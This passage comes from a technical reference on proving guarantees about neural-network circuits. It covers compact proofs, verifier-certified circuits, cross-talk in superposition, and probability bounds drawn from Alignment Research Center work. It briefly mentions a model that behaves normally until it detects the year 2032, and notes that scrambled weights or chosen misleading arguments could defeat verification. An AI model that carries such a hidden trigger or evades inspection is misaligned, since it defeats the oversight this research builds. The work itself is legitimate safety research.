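One step between neighbouring numbers, such as 40 and 41, corresponds to about 7 on the same scale. The last column of the table gives each limit converted to steps.

| How the program limits the leftover | Limit | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and look (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them, then combine the largest differences | 5.67 | 0.8 |
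| Use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Combine the largest differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The real error is about a quarter of a step, so it hardly affects the network. If the program examines each matrix separately, the bound is 23 to 1,500 times too large.

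With a limit of 14 steps, a proof cannot rule out that a number 14 below the largest gets as much attention as the largest, so it can cover only inputs on which the largest leads by more than 14. Four random numbers from 0 to 63 meet this condition about a third of the time. The strategy that uses this limit guarantees 0.293 for the same network, close to this estimate. With a limit of 390 steps, the proof can guarantee almost nothing, because the numbers span only 63.

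The limits are loose because they come from multiplying the matrices' largest singular values. This assumes that each matrix's most stretched output points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most, and the leftovers here do not line up like that. The largest singular value of their product is 7.6, but the four separate values multiply to about 30. The limit is therefore about 4 times too large after three multiplications, or about 1.6 times for each one. If the same rate held in a deeper circuit, ten more multiplications would make the limit about 100 times looser again, even if the real error did not grow.

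Gross and colleagues checked whether they had missed a pattern in the leftovers. The entries of the four matrices look normally distributed. When they replaced the entries with random ones, the largest difference in the product was 1.31 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftovers are close to random noise but do have some structure. The errors tend to be larger for larger numbers, and Gross and colleagues suggest that this is because noise matters less there, since a large maximum usually exceeds the other numbers by more. Treating the leftovers as random would give a far better estimate than any of the limits that take little compute, but the estimate would be too low to use in a proof.

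They call the general problem compounding structureless noise, and they conjecture that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small from layer to layer. One could still check the errors directly by multiplying the matrices, which takes only about 260,000 multiplications here, but the work grows quickly with the size of the network. Part of the evidence they cite is the randomly weighted error-correction layer of Hänni and colleagues, which works although no individual weight has a purpose. The conjectured difficulty resembles that of checking the restricted isometry property for a particular matrix. The conjecture is unproven and based mainly on one small architecture. A better limit might exist, as the improvement from 43 to 5.67 shows, and the 5.67 limit takes less computation than the exact value.

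### Is this noise the same as cross-talk?

Unexplained noise is whatever an explanation leaves out. Unlike cross-talk, it doesn't have to come from other features. The network that finds the largest number contains both cross-talk and unexplained noise.

The model's attention scores need only one pattern, for which 32 dimensions are plenty, so the leftover in those scores is there because training never removed it, not because of crowding. The copying step passes 64 possible numbers through 32 dimensions, so some cross-talk between numbers is unavoidable, by the rank argument at the start of this reference.

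Attention keeps this cross-talk small. When the head reads only the largest number, the correct answer usually leads every other answer by at least 7. A smaller number, if given full weight, can favour a wrong answer by about 43. A number just below the largest gets about a third of the largest number's weight, so its worst effect is about 13, which is enough to overturn the answer. For a number three steps below the largest, the worst effect is about 1. Attention thus plays the same role as sparsity in the earlier theorems, by making one input count far more than the rest. The sub-cubic proofs rely on this and cover only inputs where the largest number leads by a certain gap, usually between 1 and 5. That condition alone excludes about 7 per cent of inputs.

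Gross and colleagues never found a way to bound the errors in the copying step with little computation, so all their proofs multiply out that step's matrices in full. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the network copies 64 numbers through so few dimensions. One example is weak evidence, but the part of the network with unavoidable cross-talk was also the part they could not compress.

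Limiting the number of active features reduces cross-talk, but noise in the weights affects every input, so no sparsity condition removes it. Multiplying out the weights measures that noise exactly, whereas an exact check of cross-talk has to consider every combination of active features.

For someone verifying one circuit in isolation, however, the two are mostly the same. If the analyst has not identified the features in the rest of the network, everything arriving from them is unexplained, and pessimal ablation has to treat all of it as worst-case. In both cases, a worst-case bound has to ignore partial cancellation, and the error compounds over several layers, as it did when noise returned from inactive circuits in the hand-built networks.

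### Proofs for networks with a nonlinear layer

The networks of Gross and colleagues have no ReLU layer, where most of the computation in superposition described so far takes place. Later in 2024, two papers extended compact proofs to networks with a ReLU layer.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock face with 59 hours. Researchers already knew that these networks turn each number into an angle at a few frequencies, and that the 512 ReLU neurons double the frequency of the combined angle. They knew the second part only from running the network on every input. Yip and colleagues explained how the neurons do it. Nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency k, and the neurons that share a frequency approximate an integral together:

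$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi)\big]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right side is largest when c is the correct sum of a and b. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, at its own angle φ.

This explanation allows a short proof of how well the rectangles fit. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a rectangle's error is at most twice the distance from its neuron's angle, added up over the rectangle's width. The sum of these bounds holds for every a, b and c at once, and the program computes it in time proportional to the number of neurons. Relative to the size of the integral, the bounds for the four frequencies in the main network are between 0.48 and 0.70, while the real errors are between 0.03 and 0.05. The bounds are below 1, so they are not vacuous, but they are 10 to 16 times the real errors.

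Yip and colleagues' bound is loose because they have no efficient way to account for errors that partly cancel. These errors arise because a region where the rectangles overlap often lies next to one that they leave uncovered. The proof also covers only the integration step and does not bound the network's accuracy. The researchers trained 151 networks and computed bounds for the 100 in which every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. In the 82 per cent of cases where the integral described the neurons well, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

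Another finding shows a risk of pessimal ablation. Besides its main frequency, each neuron carries a weaker second signal, usually at twice that frequency. This second signal helps the network, though an analyst could easily have treated it as noise. It strengthens the correct answer when the two numbers are about half a turn apart at the main frequency, which is exactly when the main signal is weak. A proof that set the second signal to its most harmful value would count a useful part of the computation as damage.

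In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained bounds on accuracy itself. In their main task, the network is given two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. It has one layer of ReLU neurons and 14,400 possible inputs.

Their program first builds an idealised network that behaves exactly as the explanation claims. This network is symmetric in that its score for a candidate answer depends only on how the candidate relates to the correct answer, so one run is enough to find its margin, the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, for every input. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real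 network must be correct.

The researchers trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for testing every input. For about half of the networks, the guarantee was zero. Inspection showed that many of these differed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. Without those networks, the average guarantee rises from 50 to 92 per cent. An earlier explanation of the same task gave a guarantee of zero for every network, because the possible distance from its idealised network was always larger than the margin.

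A tight bound is strong evidence that an explanation is right. Wu and colleagues caution that a vacuous bound is weaker evidence that the explanation is wrong, because the person who turned it into a proof may have assumed a worse case than necessary.

These bounds are much tighter than the sub-cubic ones of Gross and colleagues, but the networks are also easier cases. Wu and colleagues could divide the neurons into separate circuits that each carry out their own version of the calculation, so their proof does not have to bound one circuit's effect on another through shared neurons. The errors also pass through only one nonlinear layer, so they have little chance to compound.

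### Circuits with certificates

The proofs so far begin with an explanation that people worked out by hand, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a method that finds the circuit and the proof together. It uses a neural network verifier, a program that proves properties of a network for every input in a continuous region. The researchers join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ on any input in the region. Starting from the whole network, they try removing one component at a time, and leave it out if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's.

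They certify two properties. The first concerns nearby inputs. The rest of the network is fixed at zero, and the circuit has to agree with the full network on every image whose pixels each differ by at most a small radius from a given image. The second concerns the context, and it comes closest to the contract at the start of this reference. The circuit receives one fixed image x, and the rest of the network takes any values α from an allowed set:

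$$|f_C(x \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f(x)| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } \alpha \in H(Z).$$

Here f is the full network and $f_C$ is the circuit. Z is the set of images close to x, and H(Z) contains the values that the rest of the network takes when the full network runs on an image in Z. In the earlier notation, the set of allowed contexts C is H(Z), the error ε is δ, and the correct value g(u) is the full network's output. The certificate therefore shows that the circuit agrees with the network, which may itself be wrong.

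The four test networks are image models of the kind verification researchers use as benchmarks. Each certified circuit covers three images of the same class, except in the runway network, which outputs a number instead of a class. The sizes and times in the table are averages over about 100 such circuits.

| Network | Components | Size and time, nearby inputs | Size and time, context |
|---|---|---|---|
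| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 15.8 in 10 minutes | 17.0 in 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 29.6 in 17 minutes | 34.3 in 48 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 19.2 in 50 minutes | 65.6 in 90 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 6.8 in 3 minutes | 5.4 in 3 minutes |

Standard methods, which compare the circuit with the network only on the sample images, found circuits of similar size in less than a second. The verifier then tested these circuits over the same regions. Between 10 and 47 per cent passed the test on nearby inputs, and between 33 and 63 per cent passed the test on contexts. These figures exclude tests in which the verifier ran out of time, which were 31 per cent of the context tests on photographs.

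This is good evidence that agreement on samples does not guarantee agreement nearby. The other circuits may still give correct answers, because the main test compares only the score of the correct class. The tolerance also affects the result. When the researchers instead required the digit circuits to keep the correct class ahead of its closest rival by half the original margin, 73 per cent of the sampled circuits passed, up from 19 per cent.

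In the test on nearby inputs, finding a circuit in the photograph network took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, a network with a million components would take 16 months for each group of three images. The actual time would be longer, since exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle the most capable models.

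### How much of the context a certificate covers

The set H(Z) is much smaller than the set of all values the rest of the network could take. For the digit network, the allowed images differ from x by at most 0.01 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 2.5 of 255 levels of grey, so the rest of the network takes nearly the same values as it does on x. The certificate does not cover the values it would take on a different digit, or on an image chosen to activate many unrelated features.

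A narrow range of contexts can also make a circuit look more self-sufficient than it is. If the radius were zero, the rest of the network would be fixed at its true values, and a circuit with no components would agree perfectly because those values would already determine the output. As the radius grows, the circuit itself has to determine more of the output. The certified circuits for digits grew from 11 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 17 at 0.01 and 23 at 0.05. In a further experiment, which certified both properties together for single images of digits, the procedure returned one empty circuit, which the researchers left out of their results.

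Circuits grow in the same way when they are tested on nearby inputs. At a radius of 0.05, the certified digit circuits contained about 29 of the 34 neurons. For the runway network, doubling the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 increased the average circuit from 6.8 to 7.9 of the 8 filters, so the certificate covered almost the whole network instead of isolating part of it.

Every α in H(Z) comes from a single image, so the certificate also does not cover mixtures, which are contexts where some components respond to one image and others to a second. The researchers prove that adding components to a certified circuit with both properties never breaks the certificate, provided that the set of contexts includes every mixture of its members. Real activations rarely meet this condition, because all the components respond to the same input. Without it, a larger circuit may fail where a smaller one passed.

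Superposition causes a further problem, because these circuits consist of whole neurons and filters, which may also serve unrelated features. The circuit computes its own neurons from the fixed image x, so the contexts in H(Z) do not vary the activity of those features inside the circuit. The only cross-talk there is what x produces. The context certificate limits disturbances from neurons outside the circuit, but in a network with superposition much of the interference comes from other features that share the circuit's neurons.

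## What weaker guarantee could hold instead?

One way to weaken "whatever else is active" is to certify the circuit only for activations close to those a given image produces. Other restrictions may suit circuits that share neurons, and a small example is enough to compare them.

The layer in the earlier worked example has 4,096 neurons and 65,536 features in random directions, and every active feature has a value of 1. Suppose a circuit reads the feature "the text is in French" from this layer. The circuit's contract is that its reading is within 1/2 of the true value, so that a threshold at 1/2 gives the right answer. This contract is false if any features may be active in the context, because nine well-chosen features can produce a false reading of "French".

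### At most s active features

An analyst can find the limit for this circuit by sorting the overlaps between its readout and the other 65,535 features. For a typical feature, the eight largest add up to 0.49 and the nine largest to 0.54. The sums are similar for the negative overlaps, which could hide "French" when it is present. The contract therefore holds in every context with at most eight other active features. The coherence bound guarantees only about five, because it uses the largest overlap between any pair of features in the layer.

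Proving that the limit on active features holds requires following every feature from the input up through the rest of the network, because the circuit's own weights are not enough. A limit at one layer does not carry over to the next, since eight active features make 28 pairwise ANDs true, and the next layer could represent each of these as a feature. The limit may also be false on ordinary inputs, as the released dictionaries that Borobia and colleagues measured normally use 50 or 64 features per input.

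Those counts are weak evidence about the network. Many sparse autoencoders keep a preset number of features active on every input, so whoever trained them chose the count. Shi and colleagues add that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature of the network into several, which makes the count too high. Features missing from the dictionary make the count too low, and they still cause cross-talk.

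Suppose 30 features are active and the dictionary's reconstruction accounts for 90 per cent of the activation's squared length. The remainder has length 1.7. If it points in a random direction, it typically shifts the "French" reading by about 0.03, but if it lies along the readout, it shifts the reading by 1.7. Even if the listed features caused no cross-talk, a bound based only on the remainder's length could rule out a shift of 1/2 only if the dictionary accounted for more than 99 per cent of the squared length.

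A run-time check could replace the proof by decoding each activation and raising an alarm when it finds too many features, but it would miss some contexts in which thousands of active features produce the same activation as a sparse context. In the example layer, if feature values can have either sign, other features can exactly cancel a fully active "French" with values whose combined length is only about 0.26, or about 0.001 per feature. The activation is then zero, as it would be if no feature were active, so no check that uses only the activation can distinguish the two cases.

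Engineers could instead enforce the limit by replacing each activation with a reconstruction from at most s listed features. The assumption then holds by construction for every later circuit. However, the replacement reduces accuracy, and even the best reconstructions in Vompa's tests raised the language model's prediction loss. Correct results also depend on the encoder. If it mistakes French for Italian, the circuit accurately reads the value it receives, but that value is wrong.

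### Forbidden combinations

Counting treats all features alike, although some combinations are far more harmful than others and some never occur. A contract could forbid only the harmful combinations. Evidence from trained networks gives some reason to hope that these are also rare.

Features are anti-correlated if they rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues built an extreme version into some of their toy data, where each input activated at most one feature from a set. If two anti-correlated features point in opposite directions, the overlap does damage only when both are active, so an average training loss barely penalizes it.

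In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show how closely the arrangement of features follows the data. They trained small networks on twelve features whose correlations form a cycle, like those of the months. Networks with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle when they had fewer than 6 dimensions, placed them in opposite pairs with 6 to 10, and gave each feature its own dimension with 12.

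For the "French" circuit, nobody could write out every harmful combination. Among sets of 30 active features alone, about 10¹⁰³ cause a false reading. A practical list would forbid pairs of features instead. If no two of the 1,000 features that overlap the readout most can be active together, at most one of them contributes, adding about 0.07, and every other feature adds at most 0.034. The contract then holds with 13 other features active instead of eight. This takes about 500,000 forbidden pairs, and as many again to protect against negative overlaps.

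Some forbidden pairs are easy to rule out by proof. A language model reads exactly one token at each position, so features that stand for different tokens at the same position can never be active together. Most exclusions, however, are only facts about the data. If a million texts contain no forbidden pair, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million texts from the same source contain one. This bound applies only to that source, and a different kind of text could contain forbidden pairs without any change to the weights.

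Correlated features cause a further problem, because the circuit may depend on some of them being present. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia text. In the resulting geometry, "December" adds to the reading of "Christmas", so the cross-talk helps. For a linear network whose data fits entirely within the layer's dimensions, they derive

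$$\text{cross-talk on feature } i = (1 - P_{ii})\,z_i ,$$

where $P_{ii}$ is the gain of feature i's own direction, and feature values are measured from their averages. The gains add up to the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, a word therefore supplies on average only a tenth of its own reading, and the words that usually accompany it supply the rest.

This is an idealised case, and networks with a ReLU mix this strategy with filtering. But weight decay, which is common in language model training, favours the strategy because it needs smaller weights. If "French" were stored this way, its contract would need to list the features that must be active alongside it as well as those that must not be. A French phrase quoted in a page of computer code might lack the required features, and the reading would then be too low. Prieto and colleagues note that cross-talk stops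 matching the signal when correlations in new data differ from those in training.

### A bound on probability

A weaker guarantee could allow the contract to fail with some small probability. Vompa's bound on that probability averages over random feature directions, but an analyst with a finished network can use its actual overlaps. Let $c_j$ be the amount that the "French" readout picks up from feature j, and let $p_j$ be the probability that feature j is active. When "French" is absent, the readout is the cross-talk $X = \sum_j c_j z_j$.

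Whenever X is at least 1/2, $e^{\lambda X}$ is at least $e^{\lambda/2}$, for any positive λ. Markov's inequality then gives $P(X \ge 1/2) \le e^{-\lambda/2}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$. The exponential of a sum is a product, and if the features are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values:

$$P\big(X \ge \tfrac12\big) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda/2}\prod_j \Big(1 + p_j\,(e^{\lambda c_j}-1)\Big).$$

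Every number on the right comes from the weights or from how often features are active. If each feature is active with probability 30/65,536, so that 30 are active on average, λ = 50 gives a bound of about 6 in 10 million. A proof for one circuit also gives a smaller bound than a proof for the whole layer, where adding up 65,536 such bounds gives 4 per cent per input.

The table shows how much of this comes from independence. The average number of active features is 30 in the first three rows.

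| What the analyst knows about the context | Bound on the chance of a false "French" |
|---|---|
| Features are active independently | 6 in 10 million |
| Features come in bundles of ten that are active together, and the bundles are independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| No two features are correlated, but larger groups may be | 3 in 100 |
| An opponent chooses nine or more active features | 1 |

Bundles weaken the bound mainly by making it more common for far more than 30 features to be active at once. Real features probably violate all of the first three rows, because the features active in one text tend to be related, and related features can have similar directions.

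Independence matters just as much when engineers combine guarantees. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a failure that requires three events, each with a probability of one in a million. If the events are independent, the failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and an analyst can work this out from about three million samples, whereas waiting for the failure itself would take about 10¹⁸. But if the three events always occur together, the probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

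Proving the assumption therefore requires establishing a joint distribution of features. This distribution depends on the source of the inputs and on every earlier layer, and it can change after the proof. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, warns that rare failures can become much more common when the inputs change, and gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An opponent changes the distribution on purpose, and the bound of 6 in 10 million does not cover an input that someone searched for.

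### Independence until shown otherwise

A proof has to establish independence, whereas mathematicians often assume it and see whether anything contradicts the assumption. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose making this habit precise. When nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the default estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

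and the estimate changes if someone points out a connection.

Christiano and colleagues' main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the default estimate is N/ln²N pairs. Accounting for known connections between the two numbers, such as both being odd, raises the estimate by about 30 per cent. The same default applied to primes that differ by 1 predicts infinitely many pairs, but the only pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The method therefore gave probability 1 to a false statement, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that its probabilities do not include the chance that noticing another connection will change the estimate.

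They also show the error on a small logic circuit whose last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates is true. Each AND gate is true on 3/8 of inputs, so treating them as independent predicts that the last gate outputs 1 on 30/64 of inputs. The correct fraction is 16/64, because the two AND gates share an input. Cross-talk terms from the same source are also dependent.

For the "French" circuit, the estimate would start from the first row of the table and move to the second once someone noticed the bundles. The estimate doesn't require a proof that the other features are independent, but it is only as reliable as the search for reasons they might not be.

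The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues for accepting this. A proof has to bound every interaction in a network, including accidental ones, and proving that accidental interactions have no structure is often out of reach, even for statements that almost everyone believes. The paper's example is a circuit in an image model where an early curve detector feeds a later one. Analyzing this circuit alone can't guarantee the later detector's output, because an unseen "anti-early curve detector" might cancel the signal. Researchers reasonably assume that no such neuron exists until someone finds one. The Center also estimated a network's accuracy by taking the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues and approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. This estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds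 were.

The Center proposes counting bits of surprise to judge whether a search for structure has gone far enough. One logic circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 of its possible inputs, which is a surprise of 256 bits without an explanation. The explanation is that half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half. Stating this takes 23 bits and removes all of the surprise.

In 2025 the Center set itself the target of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reached this target for wide, fully connected networks with a few layers and random weights. Without running the network, the algorithm tracks the means and covariances of the activations from layer to layer, along with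 higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution is from normal. For a fixed depth, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order $1/n^K$ at width n.

On networks with four hidden layers and width 256, the best versions sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed. They also did well on rare events, which matter most for a contract. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, the typical error stayed under 30 per cent for events that occur about once in 570,000 samples. With eight layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

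These results depend on random weights. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, particular higher-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network, so the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. The Center does not expect tracking low-order cumulants to work even when the network has one hidden layer and only its output weights are trained. Training can produce a readout that responds to exactly the combinations the default estimate ignores.

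The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of its researchers, describes the aim as breaking a network into pieces that "can't conspire against you". It reports that the Center does not fully understand a single non-trivial case with structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning. There may also be a limit in principle, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. Studying the finished circuit would not help if a network's weights were scrambled this way, so the Center plans to follow the training process as it adds structure.

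Christiano and colleagues list six properties a reasonable estimator should have, such as not changing its answer in response to irrelevant arguments, and know of no estimator with all six. They add that even a valid argument can make an estimate worse, and that someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed. A contract of this kind therefore needs protection against biased evidence as well as hostile inputs.

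A former researcher at the Center argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. "Obama" follows "Barack" because of events in the world, so we have to take this fact about the data as given when explaining the model. But if we could also take "the model behaves well in tests" as given, the explanation would be useless for safety. Cross-talk raises the same question of which facts can be taken as given, since how often "December" accompanies "Christmas" is a fact about texts, while its effect on a readout is a fact about weights. A 2026 reply from the Center uses this distinction, proposing to learn simple facts about the data from examples and to explain everything the network computes from those facts.

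Nobody has yet tested that division on a trained language model. In *Returning to ARC*, also from 2026, the Center's executive director thinks good explanations very likely exist, but sees a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. The director also estimates a 10 per cent chance that the Center will reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

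### Contracts at resets

The guarantees so far apply to a single reading. In a deep network, each error also feeds into the next stage, so it may be better to place contracts only at nonlinear resets, where the network removes small errors. The step functions and correction layers described earlier are examples.

A contract at a reset has the same form as the correction layer's contract, including a tolerance for incoming readings. Everything that has written to the layer since the previous reset must keep its combined cross-talk within that tolerance. This assumption still covers the whole context, so it needs support from one of the other four guarantees, but only for a single stage.

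Suppose the "French" readout feeds a step function that turns values below 1/4 into 0 and values above 3/4 into 1. For a typical feature, any three other active features keep the readout's error within the tolerance of 1/4, while four chosen to interfere most are about enough to exceed it. With 30 random features active and "French" absent, the readout exceeds 1/4 on about one input in 570. A steeper step, flat below 0.45 and above 0.55, tolerates any seven other active features, and with 30 random ones it fails on about 7 inputs in 100 million.

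Neither step allows as many active features as the original contract, which tolerated eight, but both help the next stage. Without a step, the circuit may pass on a reading of 0.49 for an absent feature, and a neuron that adds two such readings receives 0.98, almost as much as from one active feature. A step gives the next stage an exact value, so the only cross-talk left is what arises when the result goes back into a shared layer. The stages' failure probabilities still add up.

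Rounding does not work for circuits with continuous outputs, such as the vector rotations described earlier, so their contracts have to extend to the next point where the network makes a discrete decision.

The plateaus and basins found in language models suggest that trained networks may have such points, but the tests so far mostly measure how much later activations or the output change after a push in a few chosen directions. To show that a layer resets a feature, researchers would have to disturb many other features at once, by amounts that real contexts produce, and find that the error in the feature's reading is smaller after the layer than before it. They would also have to show that a real change in the feature passes through. Removing the neurons responsible should make errors grow in later layers, which would distinguish a reset from an output that is insensitive to the errors.

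A contract must hold for every allowed disturbance, so reducing the average error would not be enough. For a small block of neurons, a neural network verifier might prove that every disturbance up to a size τ leaves an error of at most τ′. The block could then serve as a boundary if τ′ plus the new cross-talk stays within the next block's tolerance. Bounding that cross-talk again requires summing over every feature in the layer, including those nobody has identified.
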